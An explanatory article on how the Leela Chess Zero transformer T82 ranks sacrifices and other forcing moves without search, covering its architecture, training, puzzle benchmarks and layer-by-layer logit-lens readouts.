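# How neural chess models select forcing moves such as sacrifices

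## Sacrifices, forcing moves and chess networks that play without search

A sacrifice is a move that gives up material (pieces or pawns) for a later gain, such as checkmate, a larger win of material or a lasting attack. Human players usually justify a sacrifice by working out the moves that follow it. Most chess programs do something similar by searching through many thousands of sequences of moves and replies before they choose. A neural network can choose a move without search. It takes a position and, in one fixed series of calculations (a forward pass), assigns a probability to every legal move. Saying that such a network "prefers" a move means only that it gives that move a higher probability than the others.

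Researchers have examined the intermediate calculations of such a network to learn how it comes to rank a sacrifice above or below safer moves. Most of this work concerns a single network from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine that re-creates the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero.

### A sacrifice in three moves

Chess squares are named by file, a to h, and rank, 1 to 8. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes an example position in which White has only one winning move. White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Chess players would call this a mate in two, but the interpretability papers count each turn by either side as one move, so the knight's move is the first, the pawn's capture the second and the rook's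 move the third.

The knight's move gives check, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent must answer at once. It is therefore also a forcing move, one that leaves the opponent few acceptable replies. Most forcing moves are checks, captures or direct threats. A quiet move gives no check, captures nothing and makes no immediate threat. Moving the king to a safer square is a typical example. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), a study of the human-imitating network Maia-3, defines quiet moves slightly more narrowly, also excluding moves that leave the moved piece free for the opponent to take.

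Sacrifices and forcing moves overlap, but they aren't the same. A check that gives up no material is forcing but isn't a sacrifice, and a player who offers a pawn in the opening is making a sacrifice that the opponent can often decline. Chess writers also distinguish sham sacrifices, which force mate or win the material back within a few moves, from real ones, after which the player may have to play on with less material for a long time. Test puzzles with a single clear winning line mostly involve sham sacrifices, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow positional ones.

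To count sacrifices, researchers need a rule that a program can apply. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, count a puzzle as a sacrifice if the player's material balance falls below its starting value at any point in the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. A pawn is usually worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. In the knight example, White is three points worse off after the pawn captures the knight, so the puzzle counts as a sacrifice. Because the rule applies to the whole line, it also covers a puzzle in which the player opens with a harmless check and gives up a rook two turns later. Read literally, it would also cover an even exchange in which the opponent captures first.

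A sacrifice makes a good test because a simple judgement of the position gives the wrong answer. Many good chess moves follow from rules of thumb that depend only on the current board, such as taking undefended pieces and keeping your own pieces safe from capture. By these rules, the knight's move to g6 is a blunder. It is correct only because the rook can move to h4 two turns later.

A network that ranks the knight's move first may have used information about the later rook move. It may instead have learned in training that this sacrifice usually works with a certain arrangement of king, knight and rook, and applied that pattern without representing the rook's move at all. Jenner and colleagues raise this alternative, giving the knight fork (a knight attacking two pieces at once) as an example of a move that a network could recommend from the arrangement of the pieces. The output looks the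 same in both cases, so researchers also examine the internal activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output.

### How strong a network is without search

Leela normally combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of variations and runs the network on each new position. The studies of sacrifices run the network only once, without search, and take its most probable move as its choice.

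Elo ratings measure chess strength from results against other rated players. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts weak players at about 500 points and the strongest humans at about 3000, with some variation between rating pools. The difference between two ratings is what counts. In one of the paper's matches, a version of the Leela engine with a transformer network won 846 games, lost 223 and drew 931 against a version with an older type of network. This score of about 66 percent corresponds to a lead of 112 points.

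The network at the centre of this research plays far better than most amateurs without search, that is, without explicitly calculating variations. It reached 2268 points in a tournament that Sandmann and colleagues ran, always playing its top move. As a bot on the chess site Lichess, it scored between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time control. Jenner and colleagues cite a higher figure, above 2600, for another Lichess bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network, also without search. The figures are not directly comparable, partly because Sandmann and colleagues' bots drew their first five moves at random from the network's probabilities to vary the openings.

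### From the board to 64 vectors

The network, T82-768x15x24h, is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. The last three numbers in its name mean that it uses vectors of 768 numbers and has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. A language model splits text into tokens, short pieces such as words or parts of words, and keeps one vector for each. Leela uses the 64 squares of the board as its tokens. Each vector corresponds to the same square in every layer, so the vector for g6 is a natural place to look for information about a move to g6.

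Sandmann and colleagues describe the input in detail. For each square, 112 numbers record the following:

- which piece, if any, stands there now and stood there in each of the seven preceding positions of the game, and whether each of these eight positions was a repetition (104 numbers);
- castling rights, the side to move and the count of turns since the last capture or pawn move (6 numbers);
- two constants, left over from an older type of network, that have no function.

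The board always appears from the side of the player to move, so the network does not have to learn White's and Black's play separately. Another 64 numbers for each square mark which squares some chess piece could reach from it in one move, regardless of the current position. A learned transformation then turns these 176 numbers into the 768 that the layers process.

The 64 vectors together form the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates in two steps. The attention step moves information between squares. The feed-forward step then transforms each square's vector separately, using a small network with 1,024 intermediate units, so information about h4 can reach the vector for g6 only through attention. Leela also rescales the residual stream itself after each step, whereas most recent transformers rescale only the copy that enters each step. This makes it somewhat harder to read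 off a move from an intermediate layer. Researchers number the layers 0 to 14.

### Attention and what Smolgen adds to it

Within an attention head, each square produces a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors of 32 numbers each. The head scores every pair of squares by multiplying the query of square *i* with the key of square *j*. It turns the scores for each *i* into weights that add up to one, then updates square *i* with the weighted average of all the values. A large weight from g6 to h4 means that g6 gets much of its new information from h4. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights and the network has 360 heads, so a single position produces almost 1.5 million weights.

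Attention in Leela runs in both directions, so the squares g6 and h4 can each use information from the other in the same layer. In a language model that writes text from left to right, a word can use information only from the words before it.

The most unusual part of the design is Smolgen, a module that adds a second term to the attention scores. With the usual scaling, the score of a pair of squares becomes

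score(*i*, *j*) = (query of *i* · key of *j*) / √32 + bias(*i*, *j*).

Smolgen computes the bias from the whole board. It compresses all 64 vectors into one, then uses that vector to generate a separate 64 × 64 table of biases for each head. Monroe and colleagues call the same idea Geometric Attention Bias. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which fine-tunes a later and larger Leela network, notes that the module is named smolgen in Leela's own code. In the Chessformer version, the last stage mixes learned templates, which all layers share, in proportions that depend on the position.

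The extra term is needed because the relation between two squares depends on the position, which a fixed encoding of the squares cannot express. A bishop can travel between opposite corners in one move if the diagonal is open, but not if pawns block it. Monroe and colleagues illustrate the two terms with a white rook on c1. The query-key term gives high scores to important pieces anywhere on the board, the bias gives high scores to squares a rook's move away, and their sum singles out a pinned black knight on c5.

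They also measured this division of labour, but on Maia-3 rather than T82. For a given head and square, the bias term has an average correlation of 0.77 between positions, compared with 0.23 for the query-key term. Between different squares of one position, the correlations are 0.005 for the bias and 0.82 for the query-key term. So the bias mostly carries the geometry of each particular square, while the query-key term marks which parts of the current board matter to all squares. In networks of about 4 million parameters, the module also gained 83 Elo points over a plain learned code for each square and raised the share of solved puzzles from 61.0 to 64.2 percent. A network of 2.5 million parameters with the module matched the plain version at 3.7 million.

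### From squares to move probabilities

After the last layer, the policy head turns the 64 vectors into a policy, a probability for each legal move. It derives two new vectors for every square, one for the square as the source of a move and one for the square as its target. The product of the source vector of d4 and the target vector of h4 is the raw score, or logit, of the rook's move from d4 to h4. Pawn promotions need some extra machinery, since one pair of squares then stands for several moves. The head discards the illegal moves and converts the logits of the rest into probabilities with the softmax function:

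p(*m*) = e^z(*m*) / Σ e^z(*k*),

where z(*m*) is the logit of move *m* and the sum runs over all legal moves *k*.

Under this construction, the logit of the knight's sacrifice on g6 depends only on the final vectors of g6 and the square the knight leaves. The later rook move to h4 can therefore raise that logit only if information about the rook's move reaches one of these two squares before the output.

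Suppose a position has only three legal moves, with invented logits of 2, 1 and 0. The last column gives the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which researchers use to measure most of their interventions.

| Move | Logit | e^logit | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet king move | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 0.69 |
| Knight sacrifice | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | −1.13 |
| Pawn capture | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | −2.31 |

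The network plays the quiet move here, although it gives the sacrifice about one chance in four. If some change inside the network raises the sacrifice's logit from 1 to 2 and leaves the other two logits unchanged, the sacrifice's probability rises to 46.8 percent and its log-odds to −0.13. The log-odds rise by exactly one, the same amount as the logit, and this would be true whatever the move's starting probability. That is the main advantage of measuring in log-odds. In probabilities, a change of the same size inside the network looks large for a move at 50 percent and tiny for a move at 2 percent, because probabilities change less near 0 and 1.

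Two results illustrate the size of changes in log-odds. Jenner and colleagues report that one of their interventions reduced the log-odds by 1.88 on average, which they translate as a fall from 50 to 13 percent. In a puzzle that the network gets wrong, Sandmann and colleagues lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, a drop of 1.79 in log-odds. The second effect is much smaller than the first in percentage points but nearly equal in log-odds.

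A move's log-odds still depend on the scores of the other moves, because raising one move's score lowers the probability of all the others. Litman therefore measures the change in a single move's logit, which doesn't depend on the other scores.

### The value head

The layers also feed a value head, which predicts the probabilities that the player to move will win, draw or lose. In T82, this head reduces each square's vector to 32 numbers, joins these into one vector of 2,048, and derives the three probabilities from it. The Chessformer networks average over the squares at this step. A smaller head estimates how many moves remain in the game.

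The two main heads share the whole body of the network. The value head assesses positions rather than moves, so to compare moves with it, a program has to make each one on the board and run the network on the resulting position. Monroe and colleagues estimate that this takes about 20 passes per turn. In the mating example, the value head would assess the board after the knight has reached g6, one turn closer to the mate, while the policy head has to rank the knight's move before it is made.

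### How self-play trains the policy

Leela's policy is trained on games in which a Leela engine plays against itself, not on a list of good sacrifices. The engine chooses every move in these games by searching. From the current position, the search repeatedly follows one line of moves down its tree. It favours moves with good results so far and, among moves it has hardly tried, those that the policy rates highly. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that evaluation to update the results of the moves that led there. As this repeats, the search visits promising moves more and more often.

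The visit counts then become the training target for the policy. If a search makes 600 visits and 480 of them go to the knight's move, the target for that move is 0.8. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy between target and policy, −Σ π(*m*) ln p(*m*), where π(*m*) is move *m*'s share of the visits and p(*m*) is the probability the policy gives it. If all the visits had gone to the sacrifice in the table, the loss would be −ln 0.245, or 1.41, and the rise in the move's probability from 24.5 to 46.8 percent would cut the loss to 0.76. The value head trains on the game's final result.

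According to Jenner and colleagues, T82 was trained by supervised learning on search results from an earlier Leela network, rather than on games it played itself. The objective is much the same either way. The policy learns to approximate in one pass what a search found in several hundred. This is probably not hard for most moves in most games, because the search settles on something natural. With a sacrifice, however, the search can rate the knight's move poorly at first, then play it out, find the mate and shift its visits accordingly. The network is trained only on the position and the resulting visit counts, and has to predict those counts within its fifteen layers. The loss is also an average over all training positions, so a habit that is right in ordinary play can survive even if it is wrong in the rare position where a piece should be sacrificed.

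### Two versions of T82

The main studies do not use exactly the same network. Jenner and colleagues wanted to compare the network's calculations on a position with those on a slightly altered copy, for instance one with an added pawn. But the network's input also includes the seven previous positions, and an altered board has no plausible history. Filling the history with zeros or repeats of the current position hardly changed the output in most cases, but changed it a lot in some, for reasons they could not identify. So they fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) to behave the same with or without a history, and then left the history out. The fine-tuned network was as strong as the original, both on their puzzles and in direct play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also used this version.

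Sandmann and colleagues used the original network because it is the version people play with. Lichess puzzles come from real games, so they recovered each position's history by downloading and replaying the source game. Only the altered boards in their version of Jenner and colleagues' experiment have no history. They report small differences between the two network versions on individual positions, but the same general failure in both, where some correct moves rank first at an intermediate layer but no longer do at the output.

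Jenner and colleagues and Cruz say the network has 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues say about 95 million, and none of them explains the difference. The number of layers, number of heads and vector width are the same in both accounts. The higher figure may come from counting shared parameters more than once. In the Chessformer design, all layers share the last stage of the bias module, so counting it as fifteen separate copies would include fourteen too many. With the dimensions that Monroe and colleagues give for their largest Leela network, those fourteen copies would add 14.7 million parameters, which is close to the difference, but this explanation is a guess.

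## Choosing test positions and scoring the network's moves

How often a network finds sacrifices depends on which positions count as sacrifices, how much of the winning line the network has to play, and where the positions come from. Most studies use Lichess puzzles, each with a single clearly best line. Sandmann and colleagues note that the other moves are much worse but do not always lose, so a network that fails a puzzle may still have picked a playable move.

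### Two ways to label a sacrifice

Lichess tags its puzzles with themes such as fork, pin or sacrifice. The sacrifice theme broadly covers tactics that briefly give up material and gain an advantage by force. Researchers can use the tags without calculating anything themselves, but then depend on Lichess's criteria, which can be looser than a theme's name suggests. For example, the mate-in-five theme also includes longer mates, so *Beyond Search-Imitation* kept only the puzzles with a mate in exactly five.

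Sandmann and colleagues' rule identifies a sacrifice by a fall in material below the starting value, and it can be applied to any line, tagged or not. The table applies it to the knight sacrifice on g6 and to two invented lines, showing the player's material balance relative to the start.

| | Knight sacrifice | Rook for bishop | Trade of knights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's move | Knight to g6, check: 0 | Rook takes bishop: +3 | Knight offers a trade: 0 |
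| Opponent's reply | Pawn takes knight: −3 | Pawn takes rook: −2 | Knight takes knight: −3 |
| Player's next move | Rook to h4, mate: −3 | Queen gives mate: −2 | Pawn takes knight: 0 |
| Sacrifice under the rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chess players would call the last line a trade, not a sacrifice. If the program checked the balance only after the player's own moves, it would exclude the trade but keep the other two lines. The rule also sets no minimum loss, so temporarily losing one pawn counts as a sacrifice. Counts based on this rule therefore probably include some ordinary trades and small pawn offers.

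By this rule, 26 percent of the puzzles that T82 solves in the main test set involve a sacrifice. Among its forgotten puzzles, where the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not at the output, the share is 57 percent. These figures alone can't be used to calculate T82's solve rate for sacrifices, which would also require counting the sacrifices among the puzzles it never solves at any layer.

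### What counts as a solved puzzle

The simplest method is to score only the first move. Sandmann and colleagues do this when they test the full Leela engine with search. When they test the network alone, they require it to find every player move in the principal variation or deliver checkmate.

To score a full line, a program gives the network the starting position and takes the move the network rates most probable. If that move is correct, the program plays the opponent's reply from the solution and runs the network again on the new position. In the knight example, the network chooses the knight's move in one pass and the rook's move in another. By the second pass, the knight has already been sacrificed and mate is available, so the rook's move is much easier to choose.

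The two methods can give different results when the sacrifice comes later in the line. If the line opens with a harmless check, first-move scoring tests only that check, and a network could get credit for a sacrifice it would never have played.

The exception for checkmate exists because a position can contain two different mates while the solution lists only one. *Beyond Search-Imitation* also accepts alternative mating moves earlier in the line. In its test on 100,000 Lichess puzzles, the Leela network BT4, a larger successor to T82, chose a wrong move in 6,840 of 231,739 positions, or 3.0 percent. It failed 6.15 percent of the puzzles, about twice that rate, because a puzzle requires 2.3 correct moves on average and full-line scoring counts it as failed after one mistake.

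Both methods score only the network's top move, so they don't measure near misses. In 71 percent of the positions where BT4 chose the wrong move, the correct move ranked second. A sacrifice with a probability of 30 percent counts as a failure if another move ranks higher, just like one with a probability of 0.1 percent.

### The 10,000-puzzle set

The usual test set comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024). It contains 10,000 Lichess puzzles with difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867. Lichess derives these ratings from how often people solve each puzzle, so a highly rated puzzle is hard for humans, but its solution may be short.

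T82's policy solved 88.6 percent of the set for Ruoss and colleagues, who describe their criterion as an exact match with the whole solution. Sandmann and colleagues also accept a checkmate, and they got the same result. Either this exception rarely affects the score or both groups applied it. The sampling error for 10,000 puzzles is about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. Sandmann and colleagues also found that the solve rate falls consistently as the puzzle rating rises.

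Ruoss and colleagues built the set mainly to test their own transformers. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading search-based engine, estimate the winning chances after every legal move. This gave about 15 billion training examples, and their networks learned to predict the estimates. To choose a move, a program ran the network once for each legal move and played the one with the best predicted winning chances. This method does not use search, but it needs many passes per turn, while Leela's policy needs one. The table gives their early results alongside ratings from a tournament between the systems.

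| System | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 56.1% | 1777 |
| Leela T82, policy only | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | 88.9% | 2025 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela T82, value head only | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela T82 with a search of 400 simulations | 99.6% | 2858 |

The smallest of these transformers solved as many puzzles as T82's policy but was 267 points weaker in play. The largest was about as strong as T82's policy but solved almost 7 percentage points more puzzles. Puzzle accuracy and playing strength clearly measure somewhat different things, even in these early results. (Ruoss and colleagues describe T82 as a convolutional network, an older design, but the two groups that examined its layers describe a transformer.)

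### Results for newer networks

BT4 solves 93.5 percent of the same 10,000 puzzles in a single pass per move, compared with 88.6 percent for T82. Most of BT4's failures are on hard puzzles. *Beyond Search-Imitation* reports 93.85 percent on its set of 100,000 puzzles, but only 60.0 percent on another 20,000 rated 2400 or higher. A short round of fine-tuning through self-play raised these figures to 94.9 and 62.7 percent.

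These results are grouped by rating and length of mate, not by whether the solution is a sacrifice. The mate puzzles come largely from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which sampled 20,000 positions for each length from mate in one to mate in four, and 5,000 for mate in five. *Beyond Search-Imitation* replaced the mate-in-five group with 4,465 puzzles whose mate takes exactly five moves. The lengths count only the winning side's moves.

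| Length of mate | Solved by BT4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer mates need more correct moves, which explains part of the decline, but the first move also seems to get harder. If a mate in five is as hard as an average mate in four once the first move is right, then BT4 finds the first move in about 75 percent of the mates in five (58.0 divided by 77.2). The same calculation gives about 99 percent for the mates in two. These estimates are rough, because positions with mates of different lengths may also differ in other ways.

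### Filtering with a weaker network

A simple rule of thumb, such as capturing an undefended queen, is enough to solve many puzzles. To study look-ahead, Jenner and colleagues used a smaller, weaker Leela network to filter for puzzles that such rules were unlikely to solve.

The test positions came from 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions had at least three moves, counting both sides. A puzzle was kept only if the weaker network gave the correct first move a probability below 5 percent and the opponent's reply a probability above 70 percent. The 5 percent limit also excludes some puzzles that the weaker network fails, such as one where it gives the correct move 20 percent and another move 60 percent. The 70 percent condition selects lines in which the opponent's reply is obvious, so there is little doubt about which later move the first one depends on. The knight example meets this condition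 automatically, because Black has only one legal reply.

Jenner and colleagues also required T82 itself to solve the puzzle, because if it failed, they had no reason to expect its activations to contain the correct line. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or one in forty. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same criteria and obtained 23,601.

The filter also makes sacrifices more common. In 83 percent of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues kept, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, compared with 47 percent before filtering. This usually means the opponent has captured the piece the player just moved. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may be harder for the weaker network. The filtered set is therefore well suited to studying sacrifices, but it is not typical of puzzles, let alone ordinary games. It also can't be used to measure T82's solve rate,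 because the filter kept only puzzles that T82 solves.

A more basic weakness is that the filter uses the weaker network as a stand-in for simple heuristics. T82 is larger and may have learned patterns that the weaker network lacks, including patterns for particular sacrifices. So a puzzle can pass the filter without requiring look-ahead.

### What puzzles cannot show

A puzzle set built around winning sacrifices measures how often a network plays a sacrifice when it is sound, but not how often the network's sacrifices are sound. Suppose 1,000 positions each offer a sacrifice, and 50 of these sacrifices are sound. A network that plays 45 of the sound ones and 95 of the 950 unsound ones would score 90 percent on puzzles made from the 50 positions with sound sacrifices. But 95 of its 140 sacrifices, or 68 percent, would be mistakes.

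Puzzle training can make a network much worse at chess. As a control, *Beyond Search-Imitation* fine-tuned BT4 directly on puzzle solutions, leaving out the puzzles in its two larger test sets. The network's solve rate rose from 93.85 to 96.8 percent, and from 60.0 to about 68 percent on the hard puzzles. But its playing strength fell by 258 points, and in 1,000 games against the original network it lost 730 and won 169. The paper attributes the drop to training on a fixed set of outside positions instead of positions from the network's own games. The fine-tuned network may play tactical moves in positions where no tactic exists, but this is a guess, because the paper does not count unsound sacrifices.

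To measure how often a network plays unsound sacrifices, researchers would need control positions in which a sacrifice looks attractive but fails. They could pair each puzzle with an altered version of the same position. In the knight example, they could add a black bishop that can capture on h4. The knight's move to g6 would still be check, and Black's pawn could still take the knight, but the rook's move would no longer give mate. Once an engine had confirmed that the sacrifice failed, researchers could test whether the network still preferred it. A network that relies on the arrangement of king, knight and rook might play the sacrifice in both positions. To estimate how often networks make this mistake in practice, researchers would also need a sample of ordinary game positions where unsound sacrifices are available.

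The closest existing material is the set of altered boards that Jenner and colleagues made for their look-ahead experiments. Each board differs from a puzzle by a small change to one square or piece. Jenner and colleagues kept only changes that had a large effect on T82's preferred move and a small effect on the weaker network's output, so the boards can't show how often T82 stops preferring a sacrifice that no longer works. They used the boards to trace information through T82 rather than to score its moves.

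In a few positions, a Leela network prefers an incorrect forcing move. In one puzzle from *Beyond Search-Imitation*, a knight can uncover a check from the piece behind it, but the only winning move is a double check, in which the knight also gives check. BT4 preferred a different knight move, which uncovers the check but loses. In another puzzle, it preferred a queen check that only draws, and its value head wrongly evaluated the resulting position as winning. These positions were chosen to compare fine-tuning methods, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

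Complete games provide a more general check. T82 has a rating of 2268 when it always plays its top move, which would be hard to explain if it regularly gave up pieces for nothing. But a rating combines every kind of decision, so a moderate number of unsound sacrifices could go unnoticed.

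## Reading the network's preferred move at each layer

When T82 fails a puzzle, its output shows only that another move ranked first at the end. The correct sacrifice may have ranked first at an earlier layer, or it may never have come close. To find out, researchers pass the activations from an intermediate layer through the policy head, as if the network ended there, and see which move ranks first. This method is called the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020.

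In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) tried the method on Leela Zero, an older Go network with 40 blocks of layers. Du sent the activations after each block through the policy head and compared the result with the final policy on 50 boards from real games. On two example boards, the final policy's top moves stood out by about block 10. But the intermediate policies as a whole were noisy and did not become very similar to the final one until after block 30.

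### Normalisation before and after each step

The lens works most simply in networks where each step only adds to the residual stream. In most recent transformers, an attention or feed-forward step F changes a square's vector *x* as follows:

*x* ← *x* + F(LN(*x*))

LN stands for layer normalisation, which brings a vector to a standard scale:

LN(*x*) = γ · (*x* − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the vector. The scales γ and biases β are fixed after training, with one of each for every position in the vector. (In an attention step, F also depends on the vectors of the other squares.)

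The final vector in such a network is the input plus the outputs of all the steps. The standard lens stops this sum after a chosen layer, then applies the last normalisation and the output head. This is equivalent to setting the outputs of all later steps to zero.

Leela normalises after each step instead:

*x* ← LN(α*x* + F(*x*))

The constant α gives the old vector more weight relative to the step's output, which makes deep networks easier to train. For 15 layers it is (2 × 15)^¼, or about 2.34. Each step rescales everything that earlier steps added, so the final vector is not a simple sum. T82 has two steps in each layer, so its policy head works on vectors that have been normalised 30 times, while a vector taken after layer 10 has been normalised only 22 times.

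### The lens for Leela

Sandmann and colleagues kept the idea of setting later outputs to zero and adapted it to this design. To read the policy after layer 10, a program does the following:

1. It runs the network normally up to the end of layer 10.
2. It passes each square's vector through layers 11 to 14, but sets the output of every attention and feed-forward step to zero.
3. At each of the eight remaining normalisations, it recomputes μ and σ from the current vector, keeps the scales γ and leaves out the biases β.
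4. It sends all 64 vectors through the unchanged policy head.

Each remaining step then reduces to *x* ← γ · (*x* − μ)/σ. The constant α cancels because it multiplies *x*, μ and σ.

The invented vector (4, 1, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives (1.41, −0.71, −0.71). Multiplying by scales of (1, 2, 0.5) gives (1.41, −1.41, −0.35), which is what the lens passes on. If the biases were (0, 0, 1), the normal network would also add 1 to the third number, whatever the position on the board, and pass on (1.41, −1.41, 0.65).

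A lens on a language model usually needs only the last token's vector to predict the next word, but Leela's lens needs the vectors of all 64 squares because the policy head scores each move from two of them. At layer 10, the lens scores the knight sacrifice using the vectors of g6 and the knight's starting square after that layer. The lens switches off the later attention steps, so no more information moves between squares.

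If the sacrifice ranks first at layer 10, those two vectors already contain enough information for the policy head to rank it first. If it ranks low, the network may still have computed useful information about the rook's later move to h4. That information could be in the vector for h4, which the policy head does not use to score the knight's move.

### Why the lens drops biases and trains nothing

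The readout has to keep the scales γ because everything in the final vector, including what the earliest layers wrote, passes through them. Whether to keep the biases is less clear. They may align the number formats of different layers, in which case dropping them makes the readout less accurate. They may also contain general preferences, for instance for certain kinds of move, and keeping them would then credit layer 10 with a preference that comes from layer 13. Sandmann and colleagues think the biases probably do both, and know of no way to separate the two roles.

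Keeping the biases changes the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and barely changes the set of forgotten puzzles. The lens keeps the policy head's own biases, which could tilt every readout towards the same moves.

Another way to deal with mismatched formats is to train a decoder for each layer. The best-known example is the Tuned Lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed for language models in 2023. For each layer, it learns a matrix A and a vector b, and sends A*x* + b to the output head instead of the layer's activations *x*. Training adjusts A and b to bring the resulting output as close as possible to the network's final output.

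Sandmann and colleagues object that this training penalises the disagreements between layers and the final policy that they want to study. Suppose that layer 12 often points to a knight sacrifice in positions where the final policy ranks a quiet king move first. The decoder can reduce its training error by mapping layer 12's signs of a sacrifice to a high probability for the king move. Its readout would then rank the king move first at layer 12, and the sacrifice would seem never to have ranked first.

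Their lens has no trained parts and no target to match, so it can't hide disagreements this way. But it can create false ones if a layer stores information in a form the policy head decodes incorrectly. The two methods therefore tend to err in opposite directions. If both ranked a sacrifice first at layer 12, the result would be hard to dismiss, since the trained decoder is biased against finding it.

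### How well each layer plays

If the lens produces nonsense, its moves should lose games at every layer but the last. Sandmann and colleagues tested this in a tournament with 17 players. Fifteen were the readouts after each layer, the last of which is the full network. Another was the readout of the input, before any layer had run. The remaining player was the Leela policy that Ruoss and colleagues had already rated at 2292, and this rating anchored the rating scale.

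Each pair of players played each of 200 standard openings twice, once with each colour, which gave every player 6,400 games. The players always chose their most probable move, and Stockfish ended a game once one side was ahead by the equivalent of 13 pawns. In a second tournament, the readouts picked moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, with ten games per opening. The readouts also played as bots on Lichess.

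| Readout after | Tournament, top move | Gain over previous | Tournament, random choice | Lichess, rapid games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | – | 46 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 258 | 387 | 617 |
| Layer 1 | 655 | 46 | 391 | 569 |
| Layer 2 | 730 | 75 | 469 | 669 |
| Layer 3 | 832 | 102 | 585 | 789 |
| Layer 4 | 908 | 76 | 718 | 791 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 85 | 810 | 871 |
| Layer 6 | 997 | 4 | 799 | 907 |
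| Layer 7 | 1028 | 31 | 816 | 954 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 | 2 | 813 | 954 |
| Layer 9 | 1055 | 25 | 851 | 985 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 27 | 872 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 35 | 876 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 239 | 1065 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 314 | 1119 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 598 | 1367 | 2237 |

In the main tournament, every layer rated higher than the one before. The margins of error are about 10 points for most layers and 25 for the full network, so the gains of 2 and 4 points are too small to be meaningful individually. The full network finished 24 points below the policy that set the scale, a difference within the margin of error. The August 2025 version reported a tournament half as long. It rated layer 13 at 1731 instead of 1670, but all the other ratings were within 12 points of the later ones.

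The ratings in the random-choice tournament can only be compared with each other, because the policy that set the scale still played its top move and won nearly every game, which pushed all the other ratings down. The gains in the last layers are also smaller than in the main tournament. Layer 13 is only 54 points better than layer 12, compared with 314 in the main tournament. A player that picks moves at random according to the policy's probabilities will play a blunder with a 5 percent probability about one time in twenty, even if its top move is excellent. Layer 13 seems to improve the top move much more than the rest of the policy.

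On Lichess, each bot played between 959 and 2,190 games in total, and each rating has a margin of 45 points. The site allows such bots to play only other bots, few of which are weak, so the early layers met the same opponents repeatedly and many games were duplicates. The results still agree well with the tournament. Between layers 11 and 12, for example, the rating rises by 240 to 259 points in all three time controls, compared with 239 in the tournament.

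The input readout is a useful baseline because no attention step has yet combined information from different squares. Each square's vector describes only that square, its history and a few facts about the game. The policy head can still pair a queen with a piece it could capture, but it can't account for whether a third piece defends the target. The input readout reaches a rating of 351. The policy head removes illegal moves, so no readout needs information about the rules.

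### Three phases

Sandmann and colleagues divide the layers into three phases, with fast progress up to layer 5, a plateau up to about layer 10, and a steep rise from about layer 11. The main tournament gives these average gains:

| Phase | Rating at start and end | Total gain | Average gain per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (layers 0 to 5) | 351 to 993 | 642 | 107 |
| Middle (layers 6 to 10) | 993 to 1082 | 89 | 18 |
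| Late (layers 11 to 14) | 1082 to 2268 | 1186 | 297 |

The first boundary is clear, although layer 0 accounts for 258 of the 642 Elo points gained in the early phase. The second boundary fits the figures better one layer later, because layer 11 gains 35 points, about as much as layer 7, and the large gains start with layer 12. With the boundary there, the last three layers provide 1,151 of the 1,917 points gained between the input and the output, or 60 percent. By the usual Elo formula, layer 11 would score about 55 percent against layer 10, and the full network would score about 97 percent against layer 13.

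Puzzles show a similar pattern. Sandmann and colleagues scored each layer's readout on full lines, and the solve rate rises with depth at every level of difficulty. The break after layer 5 is less distinct than in the tournament, but the late rise is clear, especially for hard puzzles, where the rate improves more than 24.8 times as fast in the late phase as in the middle one. This ratio may be large only because the middle layers hardly improve on hard puzzles. The number of puzzles solved for the first time also falls in the middle layers and rises again in the late ones.

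The ranking of moves also changes late in the network. Sandmann and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which takes the number of pairs of moves that two layers rank in the same order, subtracts the number they rank in the opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. If one layer ranks three moves as king move, sacrifice, pawn capture, and another as sacrifice, king move, pawn capture, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is 1/3.

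On 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, τ between a layer's move ranking and the final one is negative in the early layers, stays low until about layer 12, and then rises sharply. Leaving out moves that never reach the top five at any layer gives nearly the same curve. In the August 2025 version, the same measurement on three sizes of the language model GPT-2 showed an almost steady rise from the first layer to the last. T82 therefore reorders its moves substantially in the last few layers, rather than simply strengthening an early preference.

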